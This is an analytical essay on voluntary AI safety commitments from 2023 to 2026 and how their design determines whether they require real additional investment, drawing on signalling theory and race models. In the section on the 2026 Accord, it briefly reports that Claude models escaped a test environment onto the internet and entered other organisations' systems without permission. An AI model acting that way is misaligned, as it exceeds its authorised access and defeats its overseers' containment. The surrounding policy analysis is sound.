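# How voluntary AI commitments can be designed to require substantial investment

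## Voluntary AI commitments from 2023 to 2026

A voluntary AI commitment is a public promise about artificial intelligence that no law obliges the firm or government to make. Governments and AI companies have relied heavily on such promises since July 2023, when the Biden White House announced a first set with seven American companies. The European Union later passed a binding law, the AI Act, but the United States has no comparable federal statute, and much of what American companies have promised to do about the safety of their models is voluntary.

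The commitments differ a good deal in what they require. A company can sign a statement of values after a few meetings, but paying outside experts to attack a new model for three months, and holding back the release until they finish, takes much more money and time. A competitor may start selling something similar during the delay.

### Three forms of commitment

Environmental policy researchers, who have studied industry promises for much longer, classify them roughly by who writes the terms. The same classification works for AI commitments.

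The simplest voluntary commitment is a firm's own pledge. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Nobody negotiated the wording with him, and OpenAI can decide for itself when the condition is met. It can also be hard for outsiders to tell how much such a pledge costs the firm. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) also mentions that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, so the delay may have cost the company less than it appears to.

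Most of the well-known AI commitments are negotiated agreements, in which a government and a group of firms settle the text together. The government can bargain with at least publicity and the possibility of legislation, so it could in principle insist on figures and dates.

With a public programme, officials write the terms and firms then choose whether to join. The American Energy Star label for efficient appliances is an example from outside AI. A recent AI example is the review of new models that President Donald Trump set up by executive order on 2 June 2026, which allows developers to submit "covered frontier models" to the government before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that on his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked a Biden order that placed mandatory duties on developers, and that he brought back a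 voluntary review seventeen months later.

### Where the costs arise

Most of the costs in question pass through one of two inputs to AI, computing power and human labour.

Compute is the computing power that a company uses to train, test or run AI models. Companies usually measure it in chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one specialised processor working for an hour. Compute is expensive and usually scarce, so a company that uses a chip for safety testing gives up the chance to use it during that time to train its next model or serve paying customers.

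Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time. The group is small because training such a model takes a very large amount of compute. Its members watch each other closely, which matters for any promise that would slow one of them down. Nvidia, which signed several of the commitments below, is a less typical case because its main business is selling the chips the others depend on.

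Data workers label, write, rate or moderate the material that companies use to train and test their models. They mark objects in photographs, choose the better of two chatbot answers, or read violent and sexual text so that a filter can be trained to recognise it. Developers often hire them in low-wage countries through contractors, sometimes several layers deep.

Voluntary commitments could make models safer, limit the effects of AI's energy use and improve conditions for data workers, and each of these goals costs money. Safety requires staff and compute to design tests, run them many times and fix the problems they reveal. It also delays revenue, because a finished model earns nothing while it awaits test results. Data centres use a great deal of electricity around the clock, so a company that wants to limit the effects on its neighbours and the climate may have to pay for new power stations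 and transmission lines, buy clean power where dirtier power is cheaper, or leave costly chips idle when the grid is short of power. Improving conditions for data workers mostly requires higher wages, along with counselling for those who handle disturbing material and inspections to check that contractors pass the money on. A developer that pays more per labelled example than its competitors gets examples of the same quality, or perhaps somewhat better.

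### What companies have promised

The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* of 2023, the oldest of the main texts, contains eight promises on safety, security and trust. Companies agreed to red-team their models, which means having people deliberately attack them to find out what harm they can do. They agreed to share information about risks with each other and with governments, to protect the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), and to reward outsiders who report flaws. They also agreed to develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and images, to publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, to prioritise research on risks to society, and to build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

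The red-teaming commitment covers biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, the control of physical equipment, a model's ability to copy itself, and bias. It also calls for independent experts to take part, but it does not set a number of testers, a number of hours or a minimum amount of compute. The other seven commitments set no quantities either, and none of the eight specifies a sum of money, a share of any budget, a calendar date or a named auditor. The only time limit is that the companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

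Some of the wording further reduces the investment required. Where the commitments refer to particular models, they apply only to models more powerful than the best one the company already had, which excludes products on sale when it signed. A company could meet the promise to reward people who find flaws by adding its AI systems to an existing bounty programme. The promise to mark AI-generated content covers only systems introduced after the company has developed a marking tool, and it sets no deadline for developing one.

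The third commitment, on cybersecurity, is the only one of the eight with the word "invest" in its headline. It commits companies to protect their model weights as they protect their most valuable trade secrets, which they already have strong commercial reasons to do. Red-teaming also serves their commercial interests, and the signatories themselves described it as "essential for building successful products". The promises are not worthless, and researchers have since scored the companies on how well they kept them. But a promise to do what is already good for business may well not increase a company's spending.

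Ten months later, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies initially signed, including Zhipu AI of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi, which gave the agreement a wider reach than the American one. Each company agreed to define what level of severe risk from a model it would consider intolerable, and to explain how it would measure the risk and keep it below that level. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep the risk below that level.

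As written, the promise not to release a model that is too dangerous is probably the most expensive one that frontier developers have made together. By the time a company discovers the danger, it may have spent most of the cost of training the model, and it would also forgo the revenue. But each company sets its own threshold for what is too dangerous. If a company chooses a threshold it never expects to reach, the promise costs it almost nothing.

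Unlike the White House text, the Seoul text sets a deadline. The companies were to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, in France in February 2025. But the deadline covered only publication, and writing a framework costs much less than acting on it. The signatories also promised to assign "sufficient resources" to the work. This comes close to a promise of investment, but the text gives no figure, and each company judges for itself what is sufficient. The text provides for outside evaluators only "as appropriate" and gives no one in particular the job of checking.

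The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, made outside checking a firmer requirement. ("Super intelligence" is the term Trump directed federal agencies to use for AI in an executive order the same day.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as the chief executives of Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg) and Nvidia (Jensen Huang), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI. They signed after Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got from a test environment onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and after OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own.

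The Accord is short, a single page of terms and a page of signatures. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces or paraphrases most of it. Each company is to set up "four layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as its developers intend, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and they are meant to ensure that models do not break into other systems.
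2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees to it that the company repairs any faults.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with the problems they find.

Large developers already employed people to monitor models and test safeguards, so the first two layers may require little more than a new reporting line and some of the board committee members' time. The third layer could require substantial spending, but the terms leave the amount almost entirely open. An auditor might spend two weeks with a model already on the market, or might have a permanent team inside the company with access to unreleased models and the staff who build them. Both would seem to satisfy the wording,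 and the company picks the auditor. The terms, as Webindia123 reports them, set no sum, share of spending or deadline for putting the layers in place, and they don't require publication of the auditor's findings.

The Accord also carries no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, and Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The signatories did acknowledge that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, which has contributed to a dispute about whether the Accord will hasten or delay legislation. Amodei stressed to reporters that the pact was only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, treated the job as finished, according to Basu.

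The newest text, the ten Dumfries House Principles, is also the loosest. In September 2026 King Charles III invited AI leaders to Dumfries House, an estate in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts discussions on international affairs, then worked out the principles with them in confidential talks and published them on 4 December. *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the principles as saying that work on the most advanced models calls for caution, that AI must serve the environment as well as people, and that a human being must answer for the decisions with the highest stakes. The text also acknowledges "potential existential risks", according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026).

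It is unclear whether anyone signed the Dumfries House Principles. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) refers to "participants" from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* follows the BBC in calling several of the same companies signatories. The difference matters if somebody later wants to hold a company to the principles, because a participant in a discussion has promised less than a signatory.

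The published headings contain no sum, share, deadline or auditor, and the foundation says it did not aim to prescribe a system of regulation. Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) points out that there are no penalties and no body checks whether companies follow the principles. It still identifies some indirect value, because campaigners and regulators can quote the text back at a company that acts against it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, welcomed the principles but told the BBC that recent cyberattacks show companies cannot keep acting as though they alone decide what happens.

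One of the "practical implications" listed under the headings would be expensive to carry out. As Thesis9 reports it, people should be able to appeal to a human when AI plays a part in the most serious decisions about their health, education, security or treatment by the courts. Hearing these appeals would require trained staff, and many of them if AI comes to handle a large share of such decisions. Much of the cost would presumably fall on the hospitals, courts and schools that use the systems rather than on the companies that helped draft the principle.

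These texts barely mention the other two goals. The Dumfries House text warns that data centres built without involving local people, or in ways that harm the environment, may not last. This is a political prediction and commits nobody to pay for anything. A separate American promise, the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, covers who pays for data-centre electricity. The 2023 commitments mention climate change only as a problem that AI might help to solve. Data workers do not appear among the eight commitments of 2023, the four layers of the Accord or the ten Dumfries House headings, although the Dumfries House text includes a line on "fulfilling work that contributes to human dignity".

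Governments have been more willing to put figures on promises about their own spending, at least when the money is for building more AI. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including a €20 billion fund for very large computing centres. Most of the total was to come from private investors. The Commission said its initial contribution would come from existing EU programmes, so part of the €200 billion was money the EU had already set aside for digital projects.

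Including a figure in a commitment does not guarantee that it requires substantial investment, and neither does a deadline when only a document is due. Which of these commitments would cost a signatory anything to keep?

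## What separates a substantial commitment from a nominal one

A commitment costs a company something only if the company spends more than it would have without it. This difference is the additional investment. If a developer spends $80 million on red-teaming in the year after it signs a pledge, but would have spent $75 million anyway, the pledge accounts for $5 million of additional investment, even if the company advertises the full $80 million.

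A commitment is nominal if the company can keep it without additional investment, and substantial if keeping it requires additional investment that is large relative to the relevant budget. Many commitments fall between the two, and there is no natural figure at which "large" begins. One rough test is whether managers would have to cancel or delay something else they wanted to do. An extra 1% of a research budget probably wouldn't force that choice, but an extra 10% probably would.

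The relevant budget is the one the money comes from, such as the compute budget for a commitment on safety testing, or contractor payments for one on data workers' wages. An extra $50 million a year might double what a developer pays for data labelling but be tiny compared with its spending on chips. A company could make almost any promise look substantial by choosing a small enough budget, so it also helps to compare the sum with total spending.

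Outsiders cannot observe what a company would have spent without its commitment. *Voluntary Corporate Emission Targets in a Patchwork Policy Landscape* (Aldy, Toffel and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem for climate targets. In its example, a government puts a price on carbon, and a firm cuts its greenhouse gas emissions until a further cut would cost more than paying the price. If the firm announces the resulting level as its voluntary target, it has promised only what the carbon price already made worthwhile. A second firm, in a country with no carbon price, might reach the same level solely because of its pledge. An outsider can see the carbon price and the final emissions, but only the firm knows what it would have emitted without any effort and what each cut cost.

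A commitment can also become nominal when a law starts to require the same work. When a company promised in Seoul in 2024 to publish a safety framework, American law did not require it to. California now requires large frontier developers to publish one (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*), so the same promise no longer adds anything for those companies.

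### Fixed sums and shares

The growth of AI companies can have the same effect on a promise of money. Imagine a developer with a research budget of $1 billion that doubles every year. Without any pledge, it would spend 6% of that budget on safety. The table compares pledges of $100 million a year and 10% of the research budget, which are equal in the first year.

| Year | Research budget ($ million) | Safety spending without a pledge ($ million) | $100 million as a share of the budget | Additional investment from the $100 million pledge ($ million) | Additional investment from the 10% pledge ($ million) |
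|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 60 | 10% | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 120 | 5% | 0 | 80 |
| 3 | 4,000 | 240 | 2.5% | 0 | 160 |
| 4 | 8,000 | 480 | 1.25% | 0 | 320 |
| 5 | 16,000 | 960 | 0.6% | 0 | 640 |

By the second year the company would have spent more than $100 million on safety anyway, so the fixed pledge becomes nominal. Over five years it adds $40 million of investment, while the 10% pledge adds $1,240 million. These figures assume that safety spending would have grown with the budget without a pledge. If it would have stayed at $60 million, the fixed pledge would add $40 million every year, but that amount would fall from 4% of the budget in the first year to 0.25% in the fifth.

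Doubling every year is, if anything, slow for this industry. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue rose more than fourteenfold, from $787 million in 2025 to more than $11.5 billion in 2026, according to preliminary figures in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Revenue isn't a research budget, but a company whose revenue grows that fast can usually spend a lot more on research too.

The AI Safety Fund, which pays for independent safety research, is an example of a fixed sum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies set it up in late 2023. Two years later, the Frontier Model Forum, the industry association that manages the fund, still put it at "over $10 million" in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Ten million dollars was a little more than one day of Anthropic's revenue in the spring of 2025 and about two hours' worth a year later.

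Pledging a share of the budget also has weaknesses. The promised amount falls whenever the budget falls, though the pledge could also set a minimum sum. A company can shrink the budget on paper by moving some costs out of "research", so the pledge could define the budget in advance, in terms that an outside auditor could check. A safety team may also be unable to double its spending every year without wasting some of it.

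### Hard cases

A company can also meet a spending target by relabelling existing expenses. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, studied a policy that gave large tax cuts to firms whose research and development (R&D) spending passed a threshold. Reported R&D spending rose significantly, but part of the rise came from firms relabelling other expenses as R&D. Relabelled expenses made up an estimated 24.2% of reported R&D.

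Those firms were reporting to a tax authority, whereas a developer that announces its "safety spending" to the public has more freedom to relabel, because the boundary of safety is vaguer. Work to stop a chatbot from insulting customers, for example, could plausibly count as safety or as ordinary product development. Relabelling money does not add investment, and neither does moving it from one safety project to another. A company that hires outside evaluators and cuts spending on its own testing team by the same amount has not increased its investment.

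Spending that pays for itself is harder to classify. One of the White House commitments was to report what a model can do. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that every signatory had done this, which they attributed to market forces. A company that wants to sell a model has to tell customers what it is good for, so the commitment probably required almost no additional investment.

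An investment that makes a company richer is still additional if the company would not have made it without the commitment. Companies don't always make the investments that would profit them. For example, a data-centre operator might overlook a better cooling system that would repay its cost in three years, until a public energy target prompts a manager to look for savings.

Some spending, such as on protecting model weights, serves both the product and safety. It makes sense to count only the amount above what the company would spend for business reasons. If a company would have paid $30 million to keep out ordinary criminals, and its pledge requires $50 million of protection against foreign intelligence services, the additional investment is $20 million. In practice, the company itself would have to estimate the $30 million, and it has a reason to guess low because a lower figure makes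 its additional investment look larger.

A substantial commitment can also fail to make anyone safer. For example, a company might devote a tenth of its compute to a testing method that misses the dangerous behaviour it was meant to detect. Experts already disagree about which safety research is worth funding. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) questioned the industry's reliance on interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, and on monitoring a model's written reasoning, because "detection is not prevention".

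Some promises do a lot of good for almost no money. A redline is a copy of a revised document with every change marked, and software can produce one in minutes. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) examined the redline that Anthropic published when it updated its safety framework from version 3.0 to 3.1. The redline marked all five changes that altered what a commitment required. Two of the five could not be properly identified from the written summaries that Anthropic published alongside it. A promise to publish redlines is close to nominal, but redlines make it much harder for a company to weaken its other promises unnoticed.

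The cost of a commitment is a poor guide to how much good it does. Substantial commitments are still worth seeking, because some goals can't be reached cheaply. Better wages cost money, and so does the computing for a large test, which might need a million chip-hours.

### Input targets and outcome targets

A commitment's cost can differ from its worth, so it matters whether the commitment sets a target for inputs or outcomes. An input target is a promise about resources, such as spending 10% of research compute on safety, while an outcome target is a promise about results, such as the electricity used per computation or the wages data workers receive.

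Outcome targets specify the result people want from a commitment and leave the company free to find the cheapest way to achieve it. But a company may reach an outcome without doing anything. Aldy and colleagues note that a firm's emissions can fall because of mergers and acquisitions, or because the local electricity grid has become cleaner. A data-centre operator could meet its climate target because a power company closed a coal plant. Electricity per computation also falls as new generations of chips replace old ones, so a target that merely follows the expected trend is nominal, however large the percentage. An outcome target requires additional investment only if it goes beyond a realistic forecast of what would have happened anyway.

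Input targets avoid this problem, since a company can't spend 10% of its compute by luck or blame bad luck if it doesn't. But as the hard cases show, companies can relabel old spending, or keep the promise while wasting the money. Input targets also give companies no reason to look for cheaper methods, and using one might even put them in breach.

The better choice probably depends on how well outsiders can measure the result and how far the company controls it. Wages are easy to count, and a developer can largely determine them if it is willing to pay and to check its contractors. Electricity use is metered, but the target still needs a forecast to compare it with. Safety is the hardest because there is no accepted way to measure how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe. When Stelling and colleagues assessed the safety frameworks of twelve companies, every company scored below 25% on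 defining how much risk it would tolerate. The thresholds often relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

As long as that is true, a promise of resources may be the most concrete safety commitment available. A company could make the promise more useful by also promising to publish what the money paid for, including the tests that found nothing.

### How well companies kept the 2023 commitments

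Wang and colleagues carried out the most detailed check of whether companies kept their commitments to the White House. They covered all 16 signatories: the seven from July 2023, eight that joined that September, and Apple, which joined in July 2024. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a passage of the original text. The commitment to red-team models, for example, became three indicators, covering internal testing, external testing and whether the tests addressed all the listed risks.

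For each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, the researchers looked for evidence in documents the company had published by 31 December 2024. Two of them scored every pair separately. They agreed on about 76% of the pairs, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

Scores averaged about 53%, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September averaged 45%. The first group had slightly more time to publish evidence, but both had more than fifteen months, and the researchers suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's existing business better. If so, the companies with the highest scores may have needed to change the least to meet the commitments.

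Scores also varied widely between commitments. Marking AI-generated sound and images had the highest average, 92%, partly because companies that don't make models for generating them received the points automatically. Protecting model weights had the lowest average, which is given as 17% in the paper's abstract but 23% in its detailed results. The difference comes from Palantir, which is in a list of companies that scored zero but has 100% in the table of scores.

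The researchers gave no credit for work that a company kept secret, and a company has good reasons not to describe how it protects its model weights. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. The evidence therefore doesn't quite support the conclusion that companies kept the inexpensive commitments and neglected the expensive one.

A company can also score highly for weak work. In 2024, a year after the first companies signed, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* quoted Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies' safety efforts. He thought most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often poorly. He said the wording on rewards for finding flaws was so vague that a programme excluding many problems with models "arguably complies".

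More importantly for the question of cost, the scores can't show whether a company did anything because of its promise. Wang and colleagues did not score what the companies were doing before July 2023, or score similar companies that never signed. A developer that had planned all its red-teaming before the White House asked for commitments would get the same points as one that built a testing team from nothing to comply. The yes-or-no indicators also don't record spending, so a company with ten testers could earn the same point as one with a thousand.

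The researchers make three recommendations for future commitments:

1. Commitments should be precise, with a specific goal and a statement of what evidence would show that a company has met it.
2. They should be targeted at particular companies or at a particular role in the supply chain. It makes little sense to ask a company that develops few models to invest heavily in protecting model weights.
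3. They should allow the public to verify them, for example through a report six months after signing on what each company did about each commitment.

Wang and colleagues add that such reports should help clarify whether companies acted differently than they would have without the commitments. A report written six months later can only partly do this, because by then the company has an incentive to credit the commitment for whatever it did. It would help if companies also published their planned budgets before signing. They could still inflate or shrink the plan, but they would have to do it in advance and in public.

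Some companies have failed to fully keep even a promise that takes fairly little effort. Under the Seoul commitments, sixteen companies agreed to publish a document by February 2025. After the deadline, a civil-society tracker found that six had fully met the commitments, four had partly done so and six had fallen short, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

Stelling and colleagues scored the documents against 65 criteria, many of them taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, which suggests that the low scores don't only reflect the limits of what is feasible. The scores measure what companies wrote down, which may be more or less than what they do.

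The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, looked more at companies' practices. For its July 2026 index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June. Anthropic received the best grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger threshold. None of these assessments estimates additional investment either.

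### Promises that lapse unnoticed

A promise that would be very expensive to keep may still cost its maker nothing if the maker can drop it unnoticed. Corporate climate targets show how often this happens. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, traced 1,041 firms that had promised to reduce their emissions by 2020. Of these, 633 (61%) reached their targets and 88 (9%) missed them. The other 320 (31%) never reported the outcome, and the researchers classed their targets as having disappeared.

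Some of those 320 firms had replaced the old target with a more ambitious one for a later year. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) describes how Finnair stopped mentioning its 2020 target and set new ones for 2025 and 2045. Other firms seem to have expected to miss their targets. Jiang and colleagues could use disclosed emissions to work out the results of targets for absolute cuts, and 63% of the ones that disappeared would have been missed.

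News media covered only three of the 88 failures, and all three firms had admitted the failure themselves. The researchers found no significant effect of failing on share prices, environmental ratings, the tone of media coverage or the number of environmental proposals from shareholders. But announcing the targets years earlier had improved both ratings and media coverage.

Shares in FedEx and Kraft Heinz, two of the firms that did get bad publicity, fell by about 4% and 6% relative to what the researchers expected over the days around the news reports. Two cases prove little, but they suggest that investors may react when they hear about a failure. Honest firms may therefore have fared worse than those that let their targets disappear.

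The 61% of firms that reached their targets did not cut emissions significantly more than firms whose targets disappeared, so their success doesn't necessarily show that targets work. Some may have promised only what they expected to happen anyway.

AI companies' safety frameworks are newer, and most of their promises have no end date, so companies tend to change them by revising the frameworks. Zhu compared twelve pairs of successive versions from seven developers, tracing 710 commitments. Of the existing commitments that changed in substance, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. If the 173 new commitments are included, the share is a little under half. Google DeepMind, for example, had defined one danger threshold as a substantial acceleration of AI research, "e.g. 2x" the rate of 2020 to 2024. It removed the figure and the dates, and announced that it had "sharpened"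 its thresholds.

Zhu then checked whether a reader could learn about each change from the company's own account of the revision. For 64% of the changes, the account did not make clear what had changed and in which direction. The figure fell to 30% when Zhu gave credit for mentioning the general area of a change. Accounts left out weakenings more often than improvements. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because language models did most of the coding and no other person checked it independently, but two models that Zhu used as a further check produced similar results.

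Anthropic is the only one of the seven that publishes redlines, and it did so for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, to version 3.0. It explained at length why it was loosening promises that hadn't depended on what competitors did, but its account left 58 of the 86 substantive changes unclear, including the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

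## Costly signals, and promises that depend on competitors

Sincere and insincere companies can publish the same promise. Outsiders can tell them apart more easily when the promise comes with an action that is too expensive for an insincere company to copy. Economists call such an action a costly signal.

The economist Michael Spence set out the idea in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In his main example, employers can't see which workers are productive. A productive worker is worth 2 to an employer, and a less productive worker is worth 1. Getting y units of education costs the less productive worker y, but it costs the productive worker only y/2 because she finds studying easier. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Meeting the requirement raises either worker's wage by 1. It costs the productive worker 0.75, so she gets the education,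 but it would cost the less productive worker 1.5, so he doesn't. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units sorts the workers the same way, even though education in this example makes nobody more productive.

The same condition applies to AI companies. Let B be what outsiders' trust is worth to a company, C what the signal costs a sincere company, and D what it costs an insincere one. The signal is informative if

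C < B < D.

Suppose two developers each value that trust at $200 million. Each is deciding whether to let outside evaluators hold back its next model until they are satisfied. Each week of delay would cost $40 million. The sincere developer has already fixed most of the dangerous faults, so it expects a delay of two weeks, or $80 million. The insincere developer has skipped that work and expects eight weeks, or $320 million. Only the sincere developer expects to gain more than it loses, so outsiders can treat its agreement as evidence of sincerity.

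A donation to safety research would reveal little about which developer is sincere, because it costs a sincere developer as much as an insincere one. Both would give $100 million if that were expected, for example, and neither would give $250 million. The size of the cost matters less than how much it differs between the two companies. A donation could distinguish them only if trust were worth more to the sincere developer, perhaps because the insincere one expects to lose it again within a year.

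### Paying now and paying later

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways governments can make their threats and promises believable. A government sinks costs when it spends money upfront that it can't recover whatever it does next, for example by mobilising troops. It ties its hands when it arranges to be worse off later if it breaks its word, for example by making a public threat that voters will punish it for abandoning. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this also makes war more likely.

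An AI company that builds a large testing facility spends money it can't recover. Publishing a danger threshold binds the company only if customers, staff or investors would punish it for ignoring the threshold. Suppose breaking a promise saves the company G, outsiders notice with probability p, and the company loses L if they do. If the company considers only money, it keeps the promise when p × L is greater than G.

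Corporate climate targets suggest how small p can be. Jiang and colleagues found news coverage of only three of 88 missed targets. At that rate, a company that could save $100 million by breaking a promise would be better off keeping it only if it expected exposure to cost more than $2.9 billion. The necessary loss is probably much smaller for frontier developers, because they get far more attention than most firms with climate targets and journalists aren't the only people who might notice a broken promise. But a public promise constrains a company only weakly if few people check whether it is kept.

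Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021) added two kinds of signal to Fearon's two. In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied all four to AI.

| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Examples for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks the promise | Public commitments to test and evaluate models |
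| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens next | Testing facilities; licensing and registration requirements |
| Installment costs | Over time, whatever happens next | Continuing verification of AI systems; accounting for the use of chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | At the start, though the sender can later recover some of the money | Research into models that people can interpret more easily |

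Many of the commitments that would require substantial investment involve installment costs. Higher wages for data workers and a yearly share of compute for safety both have to come out of every year's budget. These commitments are evidence of a company's sincerity for as long as they last, because an insincere company would have to keep paying too. However, the company can also decide each year to stop.

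Reducible costs are weaker evidence of sincerity. If research into interpretable models also produces a better product, an insincere company might pay for it anyway.

Imbrie and colleagues' best-known example from the industry is Anthropic's decision in 2022 not to release an early version of its Claude chatbot. Anthropic gave up revenue, and perhaps the chance to become the best-known AI company, to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. Anthropic may well have been sincere, but its decision didn't stop the race. Imbrie and colleagues also warn that costly signals can be noisy and confuse some audiences. For example, an outsider in 2022 could have assumed that Anthropic held Claude back because it didn't work very well.

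### Whether rich companies can buy the signal

A large AI company might pay for a signal without meaning it. A $100 million donation would have cost Anthropic less than a day's revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Trust is also worth more to a larger company. If B in the example rises from $200 million to $2 billion, the insincere developer will accept a delay that costs it $320 million, and outsiders can't tell from the delay whether a developer is sincere.

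A signal can keep its value if its cost grows with the company. Pledging a share of the budget does this to some extent, and so does delaying a release, because a company with more customers waiting for a new model loses more each week. Other commitments can be as unwelcome to a rich company as to a poor one. For example, a developer that gives evaluators permanent access to its unreleased models and its staff may expose things it would rather hide.

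A commitment can still increase investment when the company making it is insincere. If a company pays for good safety research only to look responsible, the researchers still get the money. But it will tend to choose the spending that looks best over the spending that does the most good, and it will probably stop when people stop watching.

### Why a promise made alone may not last

Even a sincere company may stop spending on safety if its competitors don't spend too. Suppose developers A and B each decide whether to spend an extra $100 million a year on safety. Each developer's spending lowers the chance of an accident that would damage the whole industry, which is worth $70 million a year to A and the same to B. If only one of them spends, it loses $40 million of business a year to the other, which can release its models sooner. The table shows each developer's annual gain or loss in $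 million, with A's result first.

| | B spends | B doesn't spend |
|---|---|---|
| A spends | 40, 40 | −70, 110 |
| A doesn't spend | 110, −70 | 0, 0 |

Whatever B does, A is $70 million better off if it doesn't spend. The same is true for B, so neither spends and both get nothing, when each could have had $40 million if both had spent. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If A promises to spend regardless, B still has no reason to join in, and A loses $70 million a year for as long as it keeps its word.

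Under a conditional commitment, A promises to spend $100 million a year if B makes and keeps the same promise. If B refuses, A owes nothing and both get 0. If B agrees, both get 40. B can no longer earn 110 by letting A spend alone, so agreeing is now its best choice, unless it can agree and then cheat.

B's temptation to cheat depends on how quickly A would notice. If A finds out after one year and stops spending, B earns 110 once and then nothing, instead of 40 every year. Cheating pays only if B values a dollar next year at less than about 64 cents today. If A needs two years to find out, B earns 110 twice, and the threshold rises to about 80 cents. A developer that expects to win the race for good within a year or two may care very little about later years, so it would need quick checks or a heavy penalty to keep it honest.

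Conditional commitments get harder to arrange as more companies take part. If the promise binds only when every frontier developer signs, a single refusal releases all of them. The signatories could instead agree that it takes effect once developers with, say, 80% of the industry's training compute have joined, though those who join would have to accept some losses to those who don't. They also need a third party to judge whether the condition holds, because a company that can decide for itself that a competitor has cheated can easily get out of its own promise.

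### What a race model finds

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race between two teams. In each round, a team works either safely or unsafely. Safe work costs more and advances the team at speed 1, while unsafe work advances it at a higher speed, s. The first team to finish wins a large prize, and the teams split it if they finish together. But a team that wins by working unsafely loses everything with probability r.

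Because the prize is much larger than the other gains and costs, the outcome depends mostly on speed and risk. Two unsafe teams reach the prize s times as fast as two safe teams, but they keep it only with probability 1 − r. Safe work is therefore better for the two teams together if (1 − r) × s is less than 1, or equivalently if r is greater than 1 − 1/s.

An unsafe team also beats any safe team it meets, however. In the model, teams tend to copy whoever is doing best, so safe work wins out only if r is greater than 1 − 1/(3s), which is a stricter condition. In the main example, unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work:

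- If the risk is below 33%, unsafe work is better for the teams together, and it spreads.
- Between 33% and 78%, safe work would be better for them together, but unsafe work spreads.
- Above 78%, safe work is better, and it spreads.

The researchers then let teams commit to safe work before the race. A commitment took effect only if both teams agreed to it. A team could commit and keep its word, commit and cheat, or refuse and work unsafely without penalty. It could also commit and punish a partner that cheated, which slowed both teams down.

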